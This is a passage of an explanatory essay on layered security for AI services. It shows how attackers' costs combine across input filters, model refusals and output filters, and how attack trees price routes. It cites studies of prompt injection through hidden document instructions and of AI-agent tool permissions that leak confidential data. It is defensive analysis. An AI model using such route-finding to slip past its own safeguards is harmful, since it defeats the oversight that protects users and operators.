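# Layered safety systems under attack: when security is only as strong as the weakest layer and when it multiplies

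## Layers, gates, routes and four ways an attacker's costs combine

Defence in depth means guarding something with several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Engineers use it in nuclear plants, hospitals and computer networks, and companies that run AI models have recently adopted it. How much protection an extra safeguard adds depends on what an attacker has to do to get past the whole set. The difficulties of the safeguards multiply in some systems and only add up in others. In still others, an attacker only has to defeat the easiest safeguard, however many there are.

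A company that offers an AI model to the public and wants to keep it from giving out dangerous instructions might use three safeguards. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, the model itself is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and an output filter checks the answer before it goes to the user. Real services look much like this. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions, describes the major AI laboratories as converging on safeguards spread across the model, the application and the monitoring around it. One design it cites uses two dedicated classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden), one before the model and one after it.

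Each of these kinds of protection is a layer. An interface is a place where requests, data or commands enter the system or pass between its parts. The chat page, the programming interface that other companies' software uses, and file upload are all interfaces, and so is the point where the model returns its answer. A gate is a single check that belongs to one layer at one interface, and its pass rate is the probability that one attack attempt gets through it. One layer can have several gates. For example, the input filter might have a strict gate on the chat page, a looser one on the programming interface, and none where text from an uploaded file reaches the model.

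A route is a sequence of interfaces that an attacker can follow from outside the system to the harm. In the service just described, a request typed into the chat page must pass three gates, while the same request inside an uploaded file must pass only two. System diagrams tend to show layers, so a diagram of this service would show three even though the file route has only two gates.

### The hope, and where it comes from

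If three gates each pass 1% of attacks and fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred is far worse than ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, because all ten fail together only once in ten billion. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies the pass rates of its own layers in the same way, including an assumed 30% for a filter that judges what a request means. Both works make their results conditional on the layers failing independently. Dung and Mai also work out the opposite extreme, in which all ten techniques fail in exactly the same cases and the chance that they fail together is one in ten.

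In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the name of this strategy to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep networks of trenches and strong points so that an enemy who took the front line would still not break through. The builders of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save the people running it. In a 1957 report that the NRC (2016) treats as central to the idea, the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defense also failed. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered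 nuclear safety in 1958, and the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, used it in a letter to Congress in 1965.

A trench system faces an enemy who probes it, but that enemy is missing from these accounts of reactors, whose safeguards face an unfortunate sequence of failures. The picture most people now have of layers belongs to the reactor tradition. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes defensive layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving; harm usually requires the holes in many slices to line up for a moment. Reason was a psychologist writing for doctors, but Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, report that the model took about ten years to develop, under the direct influence of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model draws attention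 to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action".

Even for accidents, people can easily read too much safety into the picture. *Swiss cheese model*, from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that in hospitals the holes line up more often than independence would predict. When a hurried technologist mislabels an x-ray film and a hurried surgeon does not notice, the same hurry has caused both failures.

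An opponent makes the problem much harder. Schneier, in his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random faults, with "Satan's computer", which has to work against an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail in the worst way at the worst time. (The second phrase comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper about protocols that have only two to five messages, yet in which people kept finding bugs years after publication.) An adaptive attacker, one who knows or learns the defence and changes the attack in response, looks for a place where the holes already line up and goes there every time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering a model's training data, treats defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model as the same thing and applies them to deliberate attacks. That is reasonable, but the multiplication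 does not automatically carry over.

### The saying about the weakest link

This hope conflicts with a proverb that Schneier repeats in *Secrets and Lies*: "Security is a chain; it's only as secure as the weakest link." The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* draws the usual conclusion that defenders must protect everywhere at all times, while an attacker needs only one opening once. The philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar point about logic in his essay *Of Reasoning*, part of *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He wrote that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence behind it than the weakest link has.

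In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman argues that the proverb is wrong because properly designed secure systems aren't built as chains. They have strength to spare, like planes and bridges. The objection is half right, because a chain fails when any link breaks, while layers are meant to protect the defender as long as one gate holds. But planes and bridges mostly face wear and weather rather than attackers, and someone judging a system doesn't yet know whether it was properly designed.

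Most real systems contain both structures. The gates on each route stand one behind another, and the attacker chooses among the routes. A service can therefore have three excellent gates in a row on its chat page and still be as weak as its file upload.

### Four rules for the same three gates

Suppose three gates let through 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 attack attempts. If every fresh attempt has the same chance p of getting through, the expected number of attempts E up to and including the first success satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the attacker always makes one attempt and with probability 1 − p has to start again. Solving gives E = 1/p, so the gates individually take an average of 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts to pass. The expected number of attempts for the three gates together depends on the attacker's task.

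| What the attacker has to do | Rule | Calculation | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past any one gate | Minimum | min(10, 100, 1,000) | 10 |
| Get past all three, with nothing else known | Maximum, as a floor | max(10, 100, 1,000) | at least 1,000 |
| Get past all three, one after another | Sum | 10 + 100 + 1,000 | 1,110 |
| Get past all three in a single attempt, with no partial progress | Product | 10 × 100 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

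The minimum, or weakest-link cost, applies when each gate guards a separate route. If the 1-in-10 gate is the only thing guarding file upload, while the stricter ones guard the chat page and the programming interface, the attacker will upload files. Keeping the attacker from knowing which gate is weak helps the defender little, since an attacker who tries the three in rotation can expect to need at most about 27 attempts. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, contains a general form of this point. It takes the lowest cost among the known attacks, which is an upper limit on the system's actual security because adding an attack to the list can lower that figure but never raise it.

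An attacker who must pass all three gates needs at least 1,000 attempts on average, because the strictest gate lets through only 1 in 1,000. The average is exactly 1,000 when every attack that passes the strictest gate would also pass the other two. The two weaker gates then add no protection, as in Dung and Mai's case of ten techniques that fail together.

An attacker's costs add only if the system allows separate feedback and saved progress. Separate feedback means the attacker can learn which layer stopped an attempt, or that one layer has given way. Saved progress means a break of one layer stays usable while the attacker works on the next. In the AI service, suppose a blocked request produces one kind of error message and a refusal by the model looks different. An attacker who can tell them apart, and whose way past the input filter keeps working, needs 10 attempts for one gate, 100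 for the next and 1,000 for the last. *The structure and topology of rooted weighted trees modeling layered cyber-security systems* (Agnarsson, Greenlaw and Kantabutra, 2018) builds this additive rule into its model of a system as nested containers, each with a penetration cost that the attacker must cover from a fixed budget. In that model, a container that holds only another container is equivalent to a single container whose cost is the sum of the two.

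Extra gates add limited protection when their costs are summed. The total of 1,110 is barely above the 1,000 for the strictest gate alone, and for n gates the sum is at most n times the largest term.

The product, or multiplicative cost, is the outcome hoped for at the beginning. The chance of success per attempt is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the attacker expects to need a million attempts. This requires that the attacker has to get past every gate in a single attempt and learns nothing useful from failing. Each gate must also be as strict with attacks that got past the others as with attacks in general. Otherwise the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that all the layers let through, is not the product of the separate rates.

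Combined defences can cost an attacker more than the sum of their separate costs but much less than the product, a difference the word "multiplicative" can hide. *Security Without Detection* (2025), which proposes protecting small networked devices by making attacks expensive, calls a combination of defences "superlinear" if it costs the attacker more than the separate costs added up. It describes its mechanisms as working together as a multiplicative function, and puts the superlinear effect at 2.1 times. In the example above, the product is about 900 times the sum.

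### The chance of one attempt and the cost of success

People often confuse the chance that a given attempt succeeds with the resources an attacker uses before an attempt succeeds. In the simplest case each is the reciprocal of the other, which is probably why the confusion is so common.

If the gates fail independently, a single blind attempt has the same one-in-a-million chance against the system that obeys the sum rule as against the one that obeys the product rule. A tester who runs a fixed set of attacks against each system will therefore record the same success rate for both, apart from sampling noise. Yet the sum-rule system falls after about 1,110 attempts and the product-rule system after about a million. The difference comes entirely from what an attacker can do between attempts, which a single-attempt success rate doesn't measure.

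Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even when nobody learns anything from them. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1/1,000, that is about 63% after a thousand attempts and 95% after three thousand. Software that makes ten attempts per second can make a million in about 28 hours. Some attacks don't fit this formula. Resubmitting the same text to a filter that always gives the same verdict on it gains the attacker nothing, while an attacker who studies the refusals may become more likely to succeed with each attempt. An attack that has worked once may also keep working until somebody notices, in which case the second success takes only one more attempt.

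Attempts also use different resources. One might cost a fraction of a cent, and another might use up an account that took a week to set up. *GAUGE* measures an attack as a weighted sum of the resources it uses, such as computing time and memory. The weights can decide the outcome, and in one of its comparisons the ranking reverses once the weight on memory reaches 4.5% of the weight on time. Cryptographers usually reduce all this to "bits" of security, the base-2 logarithm of the expected guessing effort. The three gates are worth about 3.3, 6.6 and 10.0 bits, and the product rule gives a total of 19.9. Adding bits therefore assumes that the efforts multiply. Under the sum rule, the total is 10.1 bits.

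The harm determines which of the two quantities a defender should care about. Someone running a spam filter can accept a small pass rate, since each message that gets through is a small nuisance. When a secret does its damage the first time it leaks, the defender should look at the attacker's cost of the first success.

### Which rule a system obeys

The number of layers does not settle whether a system is worth 10 attempts or a million. Seven checks, best taken in order, go most of the way:

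1. Routes: which sequences of interfaces lead to the harm, and which of them is cheapest?
2. Coverage: does every route pass a gate of every layer, with no way round? (Security engineers call the absence of any way round a check complete mediation.)
3. Separate breaking: can an attacker tell which layer stopped an attempt, and keep one break while working on the next?
4. Proof: is there a theorem that the difficulties multiply for this kind of construction, and does the system meet its conditions?
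5. Shared failures: how often do the layers miss the same attacks?
6. Testing: what happens when an adaptive attacker takes on the assembled system?
7. Spending: is the next unit of effort better spent on a stronger gate, another layer or a closed route?

The order saves work, because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a small example using a model of an insurance company's AI assistant. Four layers together cut the success rate of direct injection, in which the user types instructions meant to override the system's own, from 40% to 6.0%, but also blocked 4.9% of harmless traffic. Only quarantine makes any difference against instructions hidden in a document that the assistant reads, and only access control makes any difference against attempts to retrieve records without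 permission. Multiplying the pass rates of all four layers for an attack that only one of them can stop would give a very small number that doesn't measure the attack's chance of success.

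## Listing the routes and finding the cheapest one

The insurance company's assistant had four layers, yet an attacker who hid instructions in a document had to beat only one of them. To judge a system like that, someone has to list the routes that lead to the harm and put a price on each. The usual reason for caring about the lowest price is an argument with three premises:

1. The attacker chooses which route to take.
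2. The attacker knows how strong the gates on each route are, or can find out.
3. The attacker needs to succeed only once.

If all three hold, the system is exactly as secure as its cheapest route, and better gates anywhere else add nothing.

A weak route matters more under attack because the attacker can choose which route to use. Honest users mostly come in through the main login page, so a weak recovery page that ten people a month use will cause few accidents, but an attacker can send every attempt to that page.

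Agnarsson, Greenlaw and Kantabutra (2018), in *The complexity of cyber attacks in a new layered-security model*, assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the system and its costs. They admit that no real adversary has it, but point out that an attacker with less information could do no better. The cost of the cheapest route is therefore the minimum any attacker must spend. How much more a real attacker spends depends on the cost of exploring the system. Since an attacker can try the routes in turn, the attacker's ignorance helps the defender much only if there are a great many routes, or if each failure is expensive, for instance because the operator closes the attacker's account.

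The premise that one success is enough doesn't apply to spammers, who need thousands of successes to make a profit. The main objection to the whole argument starts from cases like this.

### Drawing the tree

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) gave security engineers a way to write the routes down. The attacker's goal goes at the top, the different ways of reaching it go below, and each of those is broken into smaller steps until every step is small enough to price. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed improperly. An "or" node joins these alternatives because any one of them is enough. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which requires both listening in on a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it. An "and" node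 joins those two steps.

The analyst then works upwards from the prices of the smallest steps. An "or" node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an "and" node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the defender paid that person better, the bribe might rise to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably because hiring thugs would then be cheaper.

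Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when this calculation is legitimate. They treat a tree as a compact way of writing a list of attacks, each of which is a collection of steps. (One of their own trees, about ways to get a free lunch, unfolds into six attacks.) The price of the goal is the smallest total on the list:

cost of the goal = min over all attacks A of (the sum of the costs of the steps in A)

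Working upwards gives the same number without writing out the list, because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z).

Mauw and Oostdijk also point out that the shortcut fails for the cost of defending. To stop one attack, the defender blocks the step that is cheapest to block, and to stop several attacks, the defender adds up those costs. Suppose every attack needs step x, which costs 5 to block, together with either y (3) or z (4). A tree that lists x once gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. A tree that lists x separately under each alternative describes the same attacks but gives min(5, 3) + min(5, 4) = 7, because the calculation treats each attack separately and misses that blocking x once stops both. So an analyst who has priced the attacks this way can't simply swap in the defender's prices and rerun the calculation.

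Adding at an "and" node assumes that the attacker can save progress. Where the product rule applies, the analyst multiplies the expected numbers of attempts instead. The chances of success in a single try also multiply if the gates fail independently, and at an "or" node the attacker takes the child with the highest chance. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) treats costs, chances, damage and skill as versions of one calculation, with a different pair of rules for each. It's easy to pick the wrong pair, and an analyst who multiplies where the attacker can save progress may overestimate a system's security by a factor of hundreds.

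### A strong main entrance and a weak way back in

Take the account of an administrator at a small company, with made-up prices for each step.

| Route | Steps the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main login | password ($200), hardware security key ($50,000), approval of a new device ($5,000) | $55,200 |
| Account recovery | answers to personal questions ($100), code sent to the owner's phone ($600) | $700 |
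| Laptop that is already logged in | getting hold of the laptop ($1,000), unlocking it ($2,000) | $3,000 |

The three routes are joined by an "or" node and the steps within each by an "and" node, so taking over the account costs min(55,200, 700, 3,000) = $700. Breaking through the main login costs nearly eighty times as much, but this doesn't protect the account because an attacker can use the recovery process, which is meant for people who can't log in.

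Doubling the price of beating the security key would lift the main login to $105,200 and leave the account at $700. Suppose the company instead makes people who have lost access come to the office, and that an impostor would have to spend $20,000 to get through that. The account now costs $3,000, because the attacker goes for the laptop. The full $20,000 counts only after the company has dealt with the laptop too. The security key starts to matter once both of the cheap routes cost more than $5,200, which is what the main login would cost without it. (Some attackers change routes partway through, which gives them still more to choose from.)

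Schneier found the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. In 1999, users worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys, but his attack tree contained many easier ways to read someone's mail, such as recording the passphrase as its owner typed it. He compared relying on a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

The price of an attack depends on the attacker, so the same tree can have a different cheapest route for each kind of opponent. Schneier notes that a defender worried about organised crime has to count attacks that risk prison, whereas bored graduate students will usually avoid bribery and blackmail.

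The sum at an "and" node is too high when one step does two jobs. Suppose the company keeps its old recovery page but adds a confirmation link, sent to the owner's backup mailbox, and estimates that getting into that mailbox costs $600. The calculated cost of recovery rises to $1,300. But if whoever controls the owner's phone number can also reset the mailbox, the attacker pays $600 once and gets both, so recovery still costs $700. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues explain that the simple upward calculation fails in general when branches share a step. They also prove that finding a minimal attack is then NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast for every large tree. This hardly matters for a system with a dozen routes, because an analyst can write out each attack in full and count each of its steps once.

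Leaving out a route is the worse mistake, because the missing route may be the cheapest. Schneier's remedy is to hand the tree to someone else, let them add what they think of, and repeat, over several months if necessary, though he admits that something may still be missing. *Discovering, Quantifying, and Displaying Attacks* (Vigo, Nielson and Nielson, 2016) automates part of the work. Its program takes a formal description of a system and a price for each protected channel, then computes the cheapest sets of channels that would get an attacker to a given point and draws the tree. Designers can compare the minimum price with the protection they intended for that point. Vigo and colleagues tried the program on NemID, a login system that Danes used for public services and private companies. Such a program can search a description far more thoroughly than a person can, but the tree will omit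 anything missing from the description, such as a help desk.

### One weak gate among two hundred tools

The administrator's account had three routes, but an AI agent can have hundreds. An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls tools to read files, query databases or send email. Somebody writes a permission list (a "manifest") for each tool, stating what it may read and where its output may go. In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, Karunanithi (2026) examined how safe a whole catalogue of tools is when each manifest has a small chance of being wrong.

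The study focuses on one kind of mistake, in which a tool reads confidential data that the system should only display to the user, but the tool's permission list also allows the data to be sent to the internet. Each such tool is a separate route, controlled by its own list. The software that enforces the lists can't be expected to correct the mistake, because it relies on them. ChainCaps, the study's main enforcement engine, only narrows a piece of data's permissions as the data moves from tool to tool, but it takes the starting permissions from the list.

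If M lists are written independently and each is wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^M, which approaches 1 as M grows. But a tester who sends one attack through each confidential tool will on average see a share 1 − p of the attacks blocked, whatever M is.

Karunanithi generated 2,000 artificial catalogues of each size. About 30% of the tools in them read confidential data, and each of those tools had an 8% chance of being given a wrong list. Karunanithi then ran the attacks through ChainCaps.

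| Tools in the catalogue | Tools that read confidential data | Attacks blocked | Catalogues with at least one open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 100 | 30 | 92% | 91% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

The last column is almost pure arithmetic, and Karunanithi presents it as an argument about what testers should report rather than as a discovery. Real software could have done better than the formula if tools in the middle of a chain had removed the false permission, but they didn't. A second engine, OpenAPPA, made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 paths in the comparison. The tools in the middle, however, pass data along without restricting it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a stricter chain would catch.

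The formula also gives the highest error rate that a designer can tolerate. To keep the chance of any hole at or below a target ε, p must be at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M), which is about ε/M when ε is small. For a target of 5%, each list can be wrong at most 1.7% of the time if there are three lists, and less than 0.09% of the time if there are sixty.

All this assumes that mistakes are independent, and Karunanithi found that they aren't. Fifteen language models wrote permission lists for 28 tools, of which 19 read sensitive data. A model that was too generous with one tool tended to be too generous with the others. Even with a written policy, the number of overgenerous lists per model ranged from 0 to 17 out of 19, and the variance of these counts was 9.2 times what independent mistakes would have produced.

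When errors cluster by author, a catalogue is less likely to have any holes, because a careful author may get everything right. Karunanithi fitted a model in which each author has a personal error rate, then reset the average to 8%. In that model, a 200-tool catalogue has a hole 35% of the time, compared with 99% if errors were independent. Solving 1 − 0.92^M = 0.35 gives M ≈ 5, so the 200 tools behave like about five independent decisions rather than sixty (95% interval 3.4 to 9.2). This estimate isn't reliable for other catalogues, because twelve of the fifteen authors were small models and the clustering comes from a pilot in which between 35% and 64% of the lists were too generous, far more than 8%. Errors would probably be closer to independent in a catalogue where twenty separate teams each write their own lists.

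A further test used 114 real tools from four open-source servers, which connect AI agents to GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry. The OpenAPPA developers had already written rules for these tools, and Karunanithi used those rules as the correct answers. Working from the tools' descriptions, the fifteen models wrote catalogues that blocked 89% of attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 catalogues contained at least one open path. When the models had a written policy to follow, 6 of the 15 did. If the mistakes had been independent, the measured error rate would have left nearly every catalogue open. With the policy, the three strongest models together made only one network error in 279 decisions, but that error left one model's catalogue open even though it blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

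Testers can also miss routes if they try only one channel for sending data out. When Karunanithi gave the artificial catalogues the mix of errors that the models had made when working from descriptions alone, most of the wrong permissions concerned email and files. A test that only tried to send data over the web found holes in 30% of the 200-tool catalogues, while a test that tried every channel found them in 99%.

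### A hole that exists and a hole that somebody finds

Karunanithi counts a catalogue as vulnerable if a test that tries every confidential tool finds an open path. He states that this doesn't measure the probability of a break-in, because it leaves out whether an attacker can find the path and whether an outside control would stop the request.

A small extension of the formula shows how much that can matter. Suppose an attacker finds any given hole within a year with probability q, independently of the others. Each confidential tool leads to a break-in with probability pq, and the probability of at least one break-in across the catalogue is 1 − (1 − pq)^M. With p = 8% and M = 60, this probability is 99% if q is 1, about 38% if q is 10%, and about 5% if q is 1%.

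So an operator who learns that a catalogue almost certainly has a hole doesn't yet know whether a break-in is likely. But it would be rash to count on a small q, because Karunanithi's test tried every confidential tool automatically, and an attacker with the same access could do much the same. An attacker who gets only one try before the operator closes the account has to guess. Among the 200-tool catalogues that had any hole, an average of 13.7 tools were open with clustered mistakes and 4.8 with independent ones. One random guess among the sixty confidential tools would therefore succeed about 23% of the time in a vulnerable catalogue with clustered mistakes, and 8% of the time in one with independent mistakes. Over all catalogues, the guess works 8% of the time either way, because clustering leaves more catalogues without a hole.

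### Why most weak links go unattacked

If attackers always took the cheapest route, nearly everyone on the internet ought to be in trouble. Many people choose poor passwords and protect their accounts with questions that a stranger could research, yet most of them get through the year without apparent harm. Florêncio and Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Their answer is that someone who attacks a whole population has to make a profit on average. The name of a person's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose the research costs $5 a person, works on one account in 2,000 and then yields $1,000. The average return is 50 cents for every $5 spent, even though the lucky case looks like a bargain. Florêncio and Herley say that such an attacker faces a "sum-of-effort"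 defence rather than a weakest link. (Their sum concerns a whole population of users and has nothing to do with adding up the costs of layers.)

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most internet users can't each have a persistent enemy, because even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. An attacker who wants money has to expect more from an attack than it costs, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. One way to do this is a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, in which doubling the number of victims barely raises the cost. Most attacks take some effort per victim, so the attacker has to choose victims well.

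It is hard for an attacker to tell which people are worth attacking. Suppose a fraction d of the population would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs at least a fraction T of attacks to be profitable. Any sign the attacker uses to choose victims must then be about T/d times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to be, the ratio is 500. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, which have been refined for decades, in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among women who don't. A weak link may therefore stay safe for years because attackers can't tell whose is worth exploiting.

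Pricing the routes shows the value of an improvement that leaves some attacks possible. Fixing the recovery page raised the cost of the cheapest attack on the administrator's account from $700 to $3,000, which is a real gain. Part of Herley's complaint concerns a cruder version of the weakest-link argument, which treats a system that fails to block every attack as if it blocked none. This absurdly implies that almost no single improvement has any value.

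The rest of the objection is correct. It exposes a missing premise, that somebody wants this particular target enough to take the cheapest route, but it doesn't make that route any more expensive. Herley limits his own case to attackers who are after money and accepts the traditional model for high-assurance settings. A patient attacker with one target doesn't have to search for victims or keep up an average return. Herley mentions the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. He argues, probably correctly, that they would have struggled to make money from it, but the attack still harmed Honan.

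Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, suggests that an attacker who pays for each victim separately needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few targets. Most private email accounts don't fit that description, and their owners can probably live with a $700 recovery route. But a hospital's administrator account or a company that hosts an advanced AI model is a visibly valuable target, so anyone assessing those systems should assume that an attacker will look for the cheapest route and take it.

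Shared software can put ordinary users in the same position. If a thousand companies install the same tool catalogue with the same permission lists, an attacker can search for a hole once and use it against all of them. This makes the attack scalable, and Herley thinks everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks. The average return now gives the attacker a reason to look for the weak link.

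## Making every route pass every layer

Once someone has found the easiest route, they need to know which layers are on it, because difficulties can multiply only across gates that the attacker has to pass. An attack must defeat every layer if every route to the harm passes through a gate of every layer and all those gates check the action that takes effect. The first condition usually fails because someone forgot a gate. A failure of the second is much harder to notice, because every gate can be in place and working.

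### Layers in rows, interfaces in columns

Suppose a company's AI assistant can look up internal documents. It has three layers: an input filter, an output filter and a permission check that decides which documents it may open. People reach the assistant through a chat page, a programming interface and file upload. A table with a row for each layer and a column for each interface shows where each layer has a gate. Suppose also that every gate lets through 1% of attacks and fails independently of the others.

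| Layer | Chat page | Programming interface | File upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Permission check | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Output filter | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attacker who stays at one interface has to pass the three gates in its column, and succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the company never installed the input filter for uploaded files, that cell becomes 100%, and an attack through uploaded files succeeds with probability 1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If uploaded files also skip the permission check, the probability rises to one in 100. The other two columns remain at one in a million, but the attacker has no reason to use them.

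Write p(i, j) for the pass rate of layer i at interface j. An attacker who must stay at one interface picks the best column:

chance of success = max over j of [p(1, j) × p(2, j) × p(3, j)]

Some attackers can change interface between layers. Perhaps the assistant saves text from uploaded files in a memory that chat sessions read later, or a login obtained through one interface also works at another. Such an attacker can meet each layer wherever that layer is weakest:

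chance of success = [max over j of p(1, j)] × [max over j of p(2, j)] × [max over j of p(3, j)]

This can be far higher than the chance for an attacker who stays put, and it is never lower, because each factor is at least as large as the matching factor in any single column.

| Gates missing from the table | Attacker stays at one interface | Attacker can change interface |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
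| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, at the same interface | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two, from different layers at different interfaces | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Three, one from each layer, each at a different interface | 1 in 10,000 | certain |

In the last row, six of the nine gates remain. Every interface has two gates and every layer covers two of the three interfaces, yet an attacker who can move freely between interfaces meets no gate. Designers should assume that an attacker can switch interfaces unless they can show that nothing gained at one is usable at another.

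Adding a fourth layer to the chat page and the programming interface wouldn't close a hole in file upload, just as a stronger security key didn't protect the administrator's account when the recovery page was weak.

### When a layer cuts the attacker off

Real routes are often longer than a single column in the table, so it helps to draw the system as a map, with points for interfaces and arrows showing where requests, data or commands can pass from one to another. The attacker still takes the route whose pass rates have the highest product.

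A layer cuts the attacker off if deleting every interface where it has a gate leaves no path from the outside to the harm. An attack must defeat every layer exactly when each layer cuts the attacker off in this sense. When they all do, every route to the harm contains a gate from each layer, so a successful attack must have passed them all. If some layer does not, an attacker can avoid it by taking a route that contains none of its gates.

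The argument doesn't rely on probabilities, so it holds however the layers' mistakes are related. On its own, it guarantees only that an attack that has to pass every layer can't succeed more often than it would pass the strictest one. For a full table of 1% gates, that means at most one time in 100. Reducing this to one in a million also requires the gates to fail independently. If a layer is missing from some route, even the first guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker may be able to avoid the strictest layer.

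The definition also saves a lot of work. A system with ten stages and three alternatives at each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, too many to list by hand. But nobody has to list them to check coverage. For each layer, delete the interfaces where it has a gate and look for any remaining way through. A system with four layers needs four such searches, which a computer can do almost instantly even on a large map. If a search finds a path, that path shows where a gate is missing. (As with attack trees, the search can't find a route that nobody put on the map.)

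### One check that nobody can go round

Security engineers worked out much of this in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on the same machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on what that would take. Anderson's panel worried most about a legitimate user who writes programs to subvert the machine from inside, because defenses that keep outsiders out don't stop someone who is already allowed to use it.

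The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Always invoking the check means that the layer's row in the table has no gaps. Protection from tampering keeps an attacker from turning a 1% cell into a 100% cell. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements.

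Anderson used a machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, to show how a design can fail. The hardware had a kind of reference monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Anderson argued that the operating system could not be trusted as the monitor during those calls, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and several teams had already broken into it.

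Anderson also writes that if the check has to be suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to test. Many organisations exempt their administrator tools from the usual checks and then treat the tools as ordinary software. Under Anderson's rule, somebody must also verify the whole of each exempt program.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the unavoidable check a general design principle, which they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle also covers startup, shutdown, recovery from failure and maintenance, which a designer thinking about normal use can easily overlook. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of programs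 that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an employee loses access at noon and a gate still relies on that morning's result, the gate will let the employee through.

Their principle of fail-safe defaults helps with interfaces that nobody thought of. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, rather than permit access unless a rule forbids it. A mistake in a rule that grants permission usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains. A mistake in a rule that forbids something usually lets people in, and it may go unnoticed for years because honest users don't try to get access they shouldn't have.

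A single layer could satisfy complete mediation. The case for several layers is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, which they credit to the computer scientist Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. A full table of gates combines the two principles by requiring every layer's approval on every route.

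The easiest way to fill the table is to send all traffic through one checkpoint where every layer inspects it. But if all the layers run inside the same program, an attacker who takes over that program removes every layer at once. More generally, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend minimizing the mechanisms that all users depend on. A reasonable compromise is to keep the single checkpoint but run the layers as separate programs under separate control, so that an attacker has to break into each one.

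### Gates that approve different actions

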